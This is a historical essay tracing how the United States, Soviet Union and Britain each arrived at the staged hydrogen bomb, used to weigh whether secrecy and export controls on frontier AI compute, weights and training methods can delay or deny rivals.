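# Four independent routes to the hydrogen bomb, and whether controls on frontier AI can hold

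## The staged hydrogen bomb and the argument drawn from it

A hydrogen bomb is a nuclear weapon that uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. In early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, found a workable design. The United States kept it secret, but by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had each reached the same basic idea. Their success bears on whether secrecy and export controls (legal limits on selling goods, services or knowledge abroad) can stop an artificial intelligence (AI) capability from spreading once its principles are known.

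### Three kinds of bomb

A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A layer-cake bomb is also a single-stage weapon, but gets some of its energy from fusion. It can be stronger than an ordinary fission bomb, but there is a limit to how far designers can scale it up. The staged, or Teller–Ulam, design removes that limit by using a fission bomb to set off a separate fusion stage. Newspapers and officials have called both layer-cake and staged weapons "H-bombs", so readers need to check which type a country had when a source says it had the H-bomb by a given year.

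The lack of any upper limit on its explosive power made the hydrogen bomb a political matter before anyone could build it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to pursue the weapon. The panel expected an explosive effect some hundreds of times that of existing bombs, with no limit except the means of delivery. Six members wrote that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. But on 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered the programme to go ahead.

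### The American discovery

When Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb, nobody knew how to make one, as Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* points out. Teller had worked since 1942 on a scheme that colleagues called the "classical Super". The fullest insider account of its collapse comes from Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. He wrote it as a classified document in 1954, and it was made public as *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982). In 1950 Ulam decided on his own initiative to check the scheme without a fast computer. He and his assistant, Everett, soon found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong. Ulam and Fermi found more difficulties that summer. Between October 1950 and January 1951 Teller proposed one complicated repair after another, but Bethe thought none of them was very promising.

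The solution came in two parts. Ulam proposed a two-stage weapon in February 1951, Teller changed how it would work, and the two signed a joint report on 9 March. Teller then developed the second part with Frederic de Hoffmann, in a report of April 1951. *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026), a history by a senior Los Alamos scientist, gives this sequence. By early June everybody in the Theoretical Division was talking about the new concept, and Oppenheimer's committee, which had opposed the old one, supported it at once. On 1 November 1952, less than twenty months after the joint report, the Mike test at the Pacific atoll of Eniwetok confirmed that the staged design worked.

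The continuing dispute over who deserves the credit is partly about how hard the idea was to find. Bethe found it about as surprising as the discovery of fission in 1939. He thought that no amount of concentrated work on the old scheme would have led to it, and that it would be folly to count on such miracles. Richard Garwin, who helped design Mike, was less impressed. Chadwick quotes him as saying that Teller "thought of something everyone should have known", and also reports a recent argument that some of the ideas go back to an earlier Los Alamos paper by Emil Konopinski. If Bethe was right, four more discoveries of the same idea look suspicious and justify a hard search for leaks, whereas on Garwin's view they are roughly what one would expect of any strong group that kept working on the problem.

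### Restricted data

American law treated the idea as secret from the moment Ulam had it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs) and using that material for power. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, so it controlled nearly everything.

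Restricted data differs from ordinary secrets in two ways. An official has to classify an ordinary secret, whereas restricted data is "born classified", meaning that anything that fits the definition falls under the Act as soon as someone thinks of it, and the government's only power is to release it. The government also need not own or control the information, so a private person with no official connection can originate restricted data. That second feature later led to an awkward court case, in which the government tried to suppress an account of the weapon by Morland, a writer with no clearance. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether something an outsider could work out had really been a secret.

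US law could punish an American for revealing the design, but it could not stop physicists in Moscow or Beijing from working on the same problem. The technical details are still classified.

### What a state needs besides the idea

Bethe listed four requirements for the American success: an idea, a team able to carry it out, efficient fission bombs and fast computers. Ord (2022), who studied the first atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, sorted its prerequisites into scientific, engineering and political ones. For judging controls, it helps to use five categories: the idea, proof of possibility, tacit knowledge, scarce inputs and the will to pay. Each control usually affects only one or two of these.

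The Atomic Energy Act protected the idea more directly than anything else, but Bethe judged that the lack of it was not all that held the United States back. He wrote that there "simply are no 'three lost years'" between 1946 and 1949. He argued that an earlier discovery would have brought the bomb forward very little, because Los Alamos did not have good enough fission bombs until 1950 or 1951.

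Proof of possibility is the knowledge that a thing works, which gives a rival reason to pursue it. The Americans had no such proof. Bethe joined the work in 1950 hoping to show that the weapon was impossible, and he kept that hope until the spring of 1951. Every later programme started from a better position. The majority of the General Advisory Committee had anticipated this when it wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible. No government could confirm that its weapon worked and keep that secret because, as Bethe noted, nobody can be confident of a design before testing it, and other countries detect a test of that size immediately.

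Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, gives the example of cyclotrons, the first powerful particle accelerators. Early builders had published papers to work from but still often failed until they hired someone from the Berkeley group that had invented the machine. A second American weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in 1952, is a more relevant example. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Part of the reason was that Livermore insisted on novel designs, so a lack of tacit knowledge cannot fully explain the failures. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995)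 goes furthest, arguing that if design work ceased and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Dennis's conclusion is more modest and fits the record better. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but it does not usually stop.

Scarce inputs are the physical things a programme needs. For the hydrogen bomb these were fissile material, the fission bombs made from it and, in the early years, computers. Bethe recalled that computers in 1952 could do in days what would have taken months at Los Alamos in 1947. Trained people were scarce too. The Theoretical Division there had only 22 scientists at the start of 1950.

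Most countries have lacked the will to pay for a bomb, which is easy to overlook because the countries in the histories all had it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons of any kind, mainly because nearly all the others decided the bomb was not worth building.

### The argument, step by step

The inference from the hydrogen bomb to AI runs as follows:

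1. Once people know that a capability works, able teams elsewhere can re-derive the principle behind it.
2. Four states did exactly this with the staged design, despite strict American secrecy.
3. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, resembles the hydrogen bomb in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore secrecy and export controls on frontier AI cannot hold.

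Similar conclusions are common in writing that does not mention the hydrogen bomb. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the core techniques of AI are well known and that rival states can match the leading models within months. Lewis's *H200*, an essay named after an AI chip, argues that heavy-handed export controls have often backfired since the 1980s, usually because officials underestimated both the harm to American industry and what other nations could develop for themselves.

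The four programmes support the general claim about able teams, but four successes cannot establish how often such attempts succeed. An assessment of the claim should also consider the countries that never built the weapon, even after the idea became public, and the recent spread between AI laboratories of methods for training reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

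Whether the four states independently re-derived the design depends on what each of them knew. Independent rediscovery means reaching an idea without being told it, though perhaps knowing that someone else has succeeded. A spy's report, an old partnership, a hint from a foreign colleague, or debris analysis (the study of the radioactive material a test leaves in the air) could undermine a state's claim to it. Suspicion began days after Truman's order, when Britain announced that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Newspapers speculated that he had also passed on hydrogen bomb information.

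In the comparison with AI, there are three very different things to control: compute, weights and training methods. Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is a physical input that comes from specialised chips. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. They have no close counterpart in the bomb's history, since a stolen copy is a finished product that the thief can copy again at almost no cost. Training methods are the procedures a developer uses to produce good weights. They are knowledge, and a rival may rediscover them as the Soviet physicists might have rediscovered the staged design.

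Much of the disagreement is about that last point. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compared advanced chips to fissile material because the end product can't be made without them and few actors have enough. It added that AI lacks the sharp line between civil and military use that makes nuclear controls easier to run. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has any physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that better algorithms can also improve performance, so compute is only one input. An essay from the GPT-4 period, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, went further, predicting that secret training methods would soon matter more than a chip cluster ten or a hundred times larger. The American chip controls on China, in force since 2022, are the best available test of who is right.

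The argument has a gap even if its premises are true. The four states already had fission bombs when they tested a staged one, so their histories show how well secrecy about an idea works against rivals that have the fissile material. They are much weaker evidence about a control that withholds the material.

### Delay and denial

"Cannot hold" could mean that controls fail at denial, which is keeping a rival from ever reaching the capability, or that they fail even to delay the rival. A control that fails at denial may still be worth having for the delay, and the people who first thought about nuclear secrecy mostly judged it by how much delay it could provide.

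In June 1945, before any atomic bomb had exploded, scientists on the American project sent the Secretary of War a memorandum known as the *Franck Report* (1945). It argued that secrecy could protect the United States for no "more than a few years", because the basic facts were common knowledge, and that trying to corner the world's uranium would fail too. It said other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But the report also argued that keeping rivals unsure that the "thing does work" had real value, because they would then enter the race reluctantly and rely on guesswork.

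A year later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international agency for atomic energy. The plan would have required the United States to release information in stages. The covering letter came from a committee that included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project. The committee judged that the first release might shorten a capable nation's five-year effort by as much as a year, and would make no appreciable difference to a slower one. The estimate did not cover information on how to construct the bomb, but it is still low for people with every reason to value secrecy. The report itself took it as settled that the American monopoly "could not be permanent".

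Kapoor and Narayanan reason about AI in much the same way, but over shorter periods. They put the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available at a few months at most, and conclude that governments should focus on making society harder to damage. They still see some value in delay, because a little extra time may let defenders prepare.

It is hard to measure how long secrecy delayed a rival's hydrogen bomb, because the interval between the Mike test and the rival's first staged test includes years the rival spent on fission bombs, computers and training physicists. Bethe's point about the "lost years" applies to other countries as much as to his own. A state that had received the idea in 1951 might still have needed most of that interval to use it.

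## The Soviet Union, 1946 to 1955: espionage, fallout or invention

The Soviet Union tested its first staged bomb on 22 November 1955, three years after the Mike test. A Soviet spy had worked at Los Alamos until 1946, and Mike had left debris in the air that other countries could collect. Either could have given Soviet physicists the idea of staging, so their claim to have found it themselves should be checked against the dates.

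### The Tube, the layer cake and the staged bomb

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb began with intelligence from the United States, which started to arrive in 1945. From 1946 a group under the physicist Yakov Zel'dovich worked on the Tube, a design that followed Teller's classical Super. In June 1948 the government recruited a second group, under Igor Tamm, to help with the calculations. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, decided within two months that the Tube was unpromising and invented the layer-cake bomb instead, as Gorelik recounts in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (2020). The Soviet Union then pursued both designs.

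Gorelik dates the Soviet crash programme from that summer, well before the American one. Goncharov, who worked on the 1955 bomb and later drew on closed presidential archives, dates it later in *The Race Accelerates*. By his account, the 1948 orders only required scientists to check whether such a weapon was feasible, and top officials put off further decisions until Truman gave his order. Less than four weeks after Truman's order, the Council of Ministers ordered work on both designs.

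The Soviet Union tested its layer-cake bomb on the Kazakh steppe on 12 August 1953. It was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Four days earlier Premier Malenkov had told the Supreme Soviet that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. An aircraft could carry the Soviet weapon, whereas the American Mike device was a bulky experimental apparatus, so for a few weeks it looked as if the Soviet Union might be ahead. In September a panel of Bethe, Fermi, Garwin and Lothar Nordheim studied the debris and concluded that the bomb had only a single stage. If it counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States instead of three years.

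Soviet leaders still hoped to scale up the single-stage bomb tested in August 1953. In November the Council of Ministers ordered a much larger version, which Sakharov had promised after the test succeeded, and the order drew theoreticians away from other work. In December the weapons laboratory gave up the Tube design, after several groups had helped to show that it could not work.

On 14 January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sent a short memo to Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head. They proposed using an atomic bomb to set off a separate stage based on the layer cake. Soviet scientists had already proposed staged weapons, and Goncharov points out that this version still lacked the step that makes the design practical. The theoreticians found that step in March and April 1954, shortly after news arrived of Bravo, a very large American test on 1 March.

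A bomber dropped the finished weapon over the test site in November 1955. Its designers had cut its power by about half to protect the local population, but it was still about four times as powerful as the layer-cake test. *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) reports that a good deal went wrong that day, and that Sakharov later said the experience had changed him.

The Soviet team tested its bomb about twenty months after finding the missing step. The Americans had taken almost the same time to get from Teller and Ulam's joint report to the Mike test. The Soviets were therefore three years behind because they found the idea later, although their physicists spent those years on layer-cake work that later helped them build the staged bomb quickly.

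### What Fuchs knew

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to England in 1933, joined the British atomic project in 1941 and went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. His reports on the fission bomb probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, according to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990). He also knew the state of the hydrogen bomb work, because he attended a secret conference that Teller chaired in April 1946 to review it. He left Los Alamos that June, almost five years before the American discovery.

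A secret dispute began in 1952 over whether Fuchs's knowledge had been any use to the Soviet Union. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) challenged two beliefs he thought were widespread: that the American programme had gone more slowly than it could have, and that the Russians could have reached a usable weapon by straightforward development from what Fuchs gave them. He wrote that the calculations of 1950 had shown "every important point" of the 1946 programme to be wrong, so a Soviet project that started from Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". In a covering letter he added that Americans could only be happy if the Russians had followed that information.

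Teller replied in August that Fuchs had attended the 1946 conference, which Bethe had missed. A main principle of the new design had come up there, and Teller considered the 1951 invention "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". He thought the Russians might well be ahead.

Teller and Bethe both had a stake in the answer. If Teller was right, those who had resisted his programme, especially Oppenheimer, had thrown away a lead, but Oppenheimer had been right to doubt the old scheme if Bethe's view was correct. Both men repeated their views in 1954 at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, where Teller testified that with enough effort Los Alamos could have had the bomb in 1947.

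Soviet records opened in the 1990s show that Teller was right about what Fuchs had passed on. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) reports a talk by Vladimir Barkovsky, the Soviet intelligence officer who collected papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. The papers included a 1946 patent by Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann, which contained one of the ideas later used in the staged design. Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs had told the FBI he never passed it on.

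But Bethe was right that it helped little. Goncharov found a December 1950 report in which Khariton described the state of the Tube. The Soviet team had listed Fuchs's arrangement as a backup, because a simpler one seemed good enough, and had not analysed it. American scientists had begun to study a similar arrangement closely in October 1949, and that work contributed to the discovery of 1951.

Soviet secrecy may have contributed to the delay. Only "an extremely limited circle" knew of the intelligence, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. In March 1949 Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear project for Stalin, refused to let Tamm see it, so as not to draw "unnecessary persons to these documents". Gorelik regards this as good luck for humanity, since Sakharov was by then much better prepared than Teller to grasp Fuchs's idea. But Goncharov records that Beria changed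 his mind a year later and had the material sent for Tamm to read, and four more years passed before the discovery. This weakens Gorelik's argument, though he could still be right about Sakharov, who apparently never learned what the papers contained.

The stolen information also did harm. Zel'dovich's group kept working on the Tube until the end of 1953, more than three years after Ulam's calculations had cast serious doubt on the American design it copied. Fuchs was under arrest by then and could not pass on the result. Gorelik calls the failure of the classical Super the simplest secret of the hydrogen bomb. Of the secrets the Americans kept, this negative result may have delayed the Soviet Union most, because giving up the Tube turned its theoreticians towards a staged weapon.

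However, Fuchs's 1948 papers prompted the orders that brought Tamm and Sakharov into the work. Goncharov judges that by 1950 the two countries had about the same ideas, and that the Soviet Union got its share partly from spies and partly from its own physicists.

### A later spy

Nothing Fuchs saw in 1946 amounted to the staged design, so if the Soviets stole it, they must have had another source after early 1951. Several writers have proposed an unidentified one. Barkovsky told De Geer over dinner that he thought Fuchs had received new material from an unknown messenger in Washington in 1947 or 1948, but Teller and Ulam had not yet had their idea by then. In January 1953 a secret document disappeared from an envelope belonging to the physicist John Wheeler, and the FBI never solved the case. That document would fit the dates better, but ten months later the Soviet government ordered a larger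 single-stage bomb, which would be a strange choice for anyone who had read about the staged one.

The historian Alex Wellerstein and the policy researcher Edward Geist, who went through the declassified Soviet papers for Physics Today, found no evidence that Soviet designers had any insight into the American weapons. Even after the Soviets had a staged design of their own, they were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist also argue that the Russian security services would have claimed credit for the design if they could, since this would have discredited Sakharov, who had become the country's best-known dissident. Holloway's account supports this argument, as he describes scientists and intelligence veterans in 1990s Russia arguing bitterly over who had made the Soviet bomb.

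De Geer also reports a claim that information leaked in the other direction. Arnold Kramish, a liaison officer between the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, told De Geer that he had passed Ulam intelligence about Soviet fusion experiments shortly before the breakthrough, and that he believed it had prompted Ulam's idea. This account rests on Kramish's recollection alone. Bethe's 1952 memorandum instead traces the idea to an attempt to make fission bombs more economical.

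### Debris from the Mike test

Hirsch and Mathews accepted Bethe's case against Fuchs and looked for another source. They argued that the fallout from Mike contained the essential secret of the design, so the Americans may have given it away by testing the device. Bethe supported them in interviews, saying that the debris could "definitely" have helped and that a competent group could learn a great deal from it. He said the three years between Mike and the Soviet test was about how long he would expect it to take to analyse the debris and build a bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, had earlier thought it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the American test. He noted that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet nuclear programme, took a special interest in the fallout from American tests.

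Debris from a test can carry information about the bomb. American scientists used it to learn what type of bomb the Soviet Union exploded in 1949, and again to study the layer cake in 1953. Bethe said that the British got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The Soviet Union could therefore have learned the design in the same way, but Hirsch and Mathews conceded that they did not know whether it had, and Bethe said that he could not prove it.

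A Moscow physics journal printed their article in translation in May 1991, in the hope that Soviet weapon designers would speak out. It received a paper from them only after the authorities had lifted some restrictions. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) gave the weapons centre's own history. Goncharov's longer account appeared in the same year, and Holloway reads it as evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike.

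The dates support Holloway. On 2 December 1952, a month after Mike, Beria wrote to his officials that data he had received suggested the Americans had tested something of the layer-cake type. He ordered them to put every effort into the Soviet layer cake. The decision in November 1953 to build a bigger single-stage bomb would make no sense if anyone had read the debris correctly in the months after Beria's letter. In January 1954, more than fourteen months after Mike, two of the best Soviet theoreticians described a staged bomb but left out the essential step.

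The fallout theory could apply to Bravo instead of Mike, since the Soviet discovery came within weeks after that test. Goncharov writes that the theoreticians went over "all the available information", which could include debris. But he describes only accounts of a powerful explosion, and so far nobody has produced a document showing a useful analysis of Bravo's fallout. Debris is therefore a possible explanation of the discovery, but there is little evidence for it.

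### Vannevar Bush's proposal

The worry about debris predates Hirsch and Mathews. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had headed the panel that reviewed the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb, urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone the Mike test. The Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) names the members of a group of outside advisers that included Bush and Oppenheimer. Bethe also asked for a delay, in a letter to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that September. *Weekly document Bethe argues against Mike test 1952* (2012) discusses the letter.

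Bush had two reasons. He was sure that the test would help the Russians, because he had seen how much Americans could learn from a Soviet one. He also thought it would end the chance of a mutual promise to stop testing, which he saw as the only agreement then possible with Moscow. In 1954 he said such a promise would have been "self-policing", because each side would know immediately if the other broke it. Under such a ban, neither country could have confirmed that a staged bomb worked.

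Bush was partly right on the first point, though perhaps for the wrong reason. The American tests helped the Soviet programme, but there is little sign that their debris did. Mike led Beria to drive the programme harder, and the theoreticians learned from Bravo that a practical design existed.

The ban is harder to judge. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Stalin and Beria would have seen any American halt as a trick, stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on. He meant a unilateral halt, whereas Bush wanted a mutual commitment that each side could check. Still, when Bush made his case, the Soviet government had already scheduled a layer-cake test for March 1953. Signing would have meant giving up that test while the United States kept its lead in fission bombs, and it is hard to imagine Stalin agreeing.

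### Invention out of the layer cake

Wellerstein and Geist argue that the layer cake, which American writers long treated as a dead end, led the Soviet Union to the staged design. Their main evidence is the January 1954 memo, whose title refers to using an atomic bomb on the layer cake. Soviet designers had spent years working on the limits of a single-stage weapon, and adding a second atomic bomb was one way to overcome them. In their account, the Soviet design grew out of a weapon similar to one the Americans had considered but treated as a sideline.

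Goncharov's chronology strengthens the argument because it shows that the Soviets were interested in staging before there was any American test to copy. Sakharov had suggested the general idea in January 1949, two years before Ulam, but had no way to carry it out. In 1952, before Mike, Viktor Davidenko began pressing the theoreticians to take a staged weapon seriously, and the January 1954 memo credits him with the proposal. The laboratory's plan for 1953 included a study of it, and two other scientists submitted their own schemes that year.

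In early 1954 the Soviet designers ran out of alternatives. They had abandoned the Tube, and the larger layer cake was looking less promising. Then they learned of Bravo. In Goncharov's account, it was finally clear that an effective method existed, that the Americans had it, and that it could be neither of the designs the Soviet Union had tried, so "the only thing left was a two-stage scheme." Mike had not had this effect, because Beria took it for a kind of layer cake and the theoreticians still had other designs to work on. Knowing that an effective method existed helped them much more once they could rule out the wrong designs.

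The evidence is weakest at the most important point, because no surviving paper from March or April 1954 records who found the missing step. Goncharov says that work went too fast for anyone to write such papers. The only document that bears on priority is an August progress report, which credits a team effort by two groups and names Zel'dovich, Sakharov and Yuri Trutnev. Lev Feoktistov, who was there, recalled only rumours about whose idea it was. Someone convinced that there was a leak could still place it in those weeks. Goncharov was also a member of the team whose originality he defends, and foreign scholars cannot see the archive he used. Even so, the papers from before the gap show a group with the general idea, no workable version of it and serious doubts, and those from after it show the same group with calculations under way, as one would expect if the group had found the step itself.

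Work on the layer cake also helped the Soviet Union use the idea after finding it, because it had provided the laboratory with materials, methods of calculation and experienced people. The title page of the final theoretical report of June 1955 lists 31 physicists, more than the whole Los Alamos Theoretical Division had at the start of 1950.

### Bethe's accidents

In 1952 Bethe wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had taken a similar course to the Americans. He attributed the American discovery to three pieces of luck: Los Alamos happened to choose one experiment over two others for a test in 1951, Teller made a bold extrapolation from it, and Ulam's suggestion arrived at the right moment. Bethe wrote that none of these steps was obvious, and that the calculations of 1950 "would have led nearly every scientist to give up".

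The Soviet physicists reached the design by a different course from the Americans. Bethe had estimated the chance of repeating the American sequence, and he may well have been right about that. But whether secrecy works depends on the chance of reaching the design by any route, which is larger and which he could not have judged from American experience alone. He was also thinking of a rival with no proof that the bomb could work, and by the spring of 1954 the Soviet physicists had that proof.

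The Soviet case also counts against Teller's view. If the discovery had been a slight modification of the ideas of 1946, a group that included Zel'dovich and Sakharov and had Fuchs's papers from 1948 on should not have needed another six years to make it.

Gorelik keeps more of Bethe's position. He thinks each discovery depended on a rare mind, Teller's in the United States and Sakharov's in the Soviet Union, and quotes Zel'dovich saying that he could take the measure of other physicists but that Sakharov was "something else". But Zel'dovich and Sakharov wrote in the 1955 report that several people had independently submitted some of the ideas at the same time. They may have been generous to colleagues, or wary because claiming credit could be dangerous. If they meant it, quite a few people in that laboratory could have come up with the idea by 1954.

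Bethe's later support for the debris theory should carry less weight for the same reason. Someone who believes a discovery was a near-miracle will look for a hint when a rival repeats it, and by 1952 Bethe had already ruled out Fuchs as the source. His interviews show that a leading expert found the theory plausible, but they are not separate evidence that the Soviets learned the idea from debris.

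## Britain, 1954 to 1958: a former partner shut out

Bethe could only guess how the Soviet Union had found the staged design, but he said he knew how Britain had. In 1989 he told Hirsch and Mathews that the United States had given British scientists debris from the Soviet test of November 1955, and that they got the idea from it. If he was right, the United States gave its closest ally material that revealed a secret American law barred it from sharing. British records support only part of his account.

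### The cut-off of 1946

British physicists had helped build the first atomic bombs. William Penney, who later ran Britain's own weapons programme, was a member of the wartime British Mission at Los Alamos (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). The British government saw the bomb as a joint discovery, and in November 1945 Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee agreed that full cooperation would continue. Nine months later the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act in Britain, made it illegal to pass restricted data to any other country. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before.

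The British still had the knowledge they had gained before the Act. They tested a fission bomb in October 1952, a month before Mike. The physicist Norman Dombey and the military historian Eric Grove, in the London Review of Books' *Britain's thermonuclear bluff* (1992), write that this was not particularly difficult, because Penney and several of his team had worked on the American bomb and knew what to do. Their main problem was making enough plutonium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) calls the British atomic bomb both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project.

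The wartime partnership helped Britain much less with the hydrogen bomb. *John Ward* (Dombey, 2020), a memoir of a physicist who worked on the British weapon, describes notes that a member of the British Mission took at Fermi's 1945 lectures on the classical Super. Copies of the notes went to London. Fuchs and another British scientist, Egon Bretscher, attended Teller's 1946 conference. Britain therefore started with roughly the same information that Fuchs had given Moscow.

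The cut-off was never complete. A 1948 agreement allowed limited exchanges, and the United States used it to share what it had learned about the Soviet layer-cake test. In *Spying on the Nuclear Bear*, a history of British and American intelligence on the Soviet programme, Goodman describes how the two services got round the legal restrictions. In 1954 the United States even let British aircraft collect samples from the clouds of its hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. Norris (1992) writes in *Questions on the British H-Bomb* that this was in return for American access to British tests in Australia.

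### The decision to build

The American tests of spring 1954, which included Bravo, persuaded Winston Churchill's government that Britain needed a hydrogen bomb. In June, a small committee of ministers decided to build one. The full Cabinet agreed on 27 July, after some members complained that nobody had consulted them. Churchill told them that Britain could not expect to keep its influence as a world power without "the most up-to-date nuclear weapons". Norris writes that the British worried more about American adventurism than Soviet aggression, and hoped that their own bomb would give them some influence over Washington.

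They also hoped it would persuade the Americans to reopen the exchange. The McMahon Act had therefore given Britain an extra reason to build the weapon, because Britain would have had less need to prove itself if it had already shared the American secrets.

### What Aldermaston knew

Britain developed the bomb at Aldermaston, the weapons laboratory in Berkshire that Penney directed. William Cook arrived from the Admiralty in September 1954 as his deputy and took charge of work on the hydrogen bomb. Civil service pay made it hard to recruit good people, but by 1955 the laboratory had 82 theoretical physicists.

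In January 1955 Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that he and his experts were "confident that we have the secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Dombey and Grove suspect that Britain had the failed classical Super. Penney was more cautious, and later events suggest he was right.

In June 1955 Aldermaston hired John Ward, a young theoretician well known for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter. By Ward's account, Penney called in him and a colleague, Keith Roberts, a few days later and told them that the laboratory knew very little about the American weapon beyond the fact that it had two stages. Ward and Roberts had to work out the rest.

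Ward left after six months and later said that he had reinvented the Teller–Ulam design by himself. Lorna Arnold examined the claim in an appendix to the official history, *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001), and concluded that his concept was not the basis of the British bombs. Katherine Pyne, who succeeded her as Aldermaston's historian, re-examined the evidence. She thought Ward might "possibly" have contributed one key concept, but found that other people were working on the same ideas and that how to build a bomb was still unclear when he left.

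Dombey, who knew Ward, thinks both historians missed the point because they were not physicists. He argues that Ward had the decisive insight and that Roberts wrote it up in a paper in December 1955. But he infers the paper's contents from its title, its date and a reference to Ward, and he reconstructs Ward's reasoning partly from a conversation in 1992. Ward wrote none of the 123 papers that Aldermaston's theoreticians produced in 1955. Pyne's account is probably safer, since she read the minutes and drawings, although her thesis is held at Aldermaston, where outsiders cannot check it.

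Neither version explains how Penney knew that the American bomb had two stages. Dombey guesses that he learned it on visits to Los Alamos. According to a second-hand report, Penney often dined with old colleagues in the United States and learned a good deal from them. Norris suggests that samples from the 1954 tests may also have provided early clues. Nobody has produced a document that settles the matter. If an American friend told Penney, the British did not rediscover staging and only worked out for themselves how to turn it into a usable design.

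### The Soviet debris

Bethe's story does not fit the dates if he meant that the British learned about staging from the debris of the Soviet test on 22 November 1955. Penney had told Ward about the two stages that June, if Ward remembered correctly, and Arnold found that Penney knew of them by September at the latest.

But Bethe was referring only to how the second stage worked, and the British were still unsure about that in late 1955. They were not even sure how many stages they needed. Penney's early proposal had three, which he called Tom, Dick and Harry. The debris showed that the Soviet bomb had two. A paper of January 1956 was still based on three, but by April Aldermaston had settled on a two-stage design that its later bombs resembled.

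So the debris probably helped, and it came at a useful moment, but Bethe's claim that it "gave them the idea" is too strong. He was repeating in 1989 what British scientists had told him in 1960, and his memory of the timing was imprecise. He thought they had needed about three years to build a bomb after studying the debris, but they tested a staged device within eighteen months and had a successful one within two years. The written evidence also has gaps. Arnold had full access to Aldermaston's files when researching *Britain and the H-Bomb*, but the files were poor and some had been lost.

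Bethe said the Americans gave the British some debris from every Soviet test because they wanted a second opinion. That was a sensible reason, but they probably could not have got that opinion without also teaching the British something about hydrogen bombs.

### The Grapple tests

Public alarm about fallout had led to talk of a ban on testing, which might come before Aldermaston had a hydrogen bomb to test. As a fallback, Penney's team prepared a very large fission bomb. In June 1956 Prime Minister Anthony Eden announced tests "in the megaton range" (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT). The test series, called Operation Grapple, began in the central Pacific in May 1957.

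| Date | Test | Yield in megatons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | Short Granite | about 0.3 | Staged bomb, well below its intended power |
| 31 May 1957 | Orange Herald | 0.7 to 0.8 | Large fission bomb, the insurance design |
| 19 June 1957 | Purple Granite | about 0.2 | Staged bomb, weaker than the first |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X | 1.8 | First successful British hydrogen bomb |
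| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y | about 3 | Largest British test |

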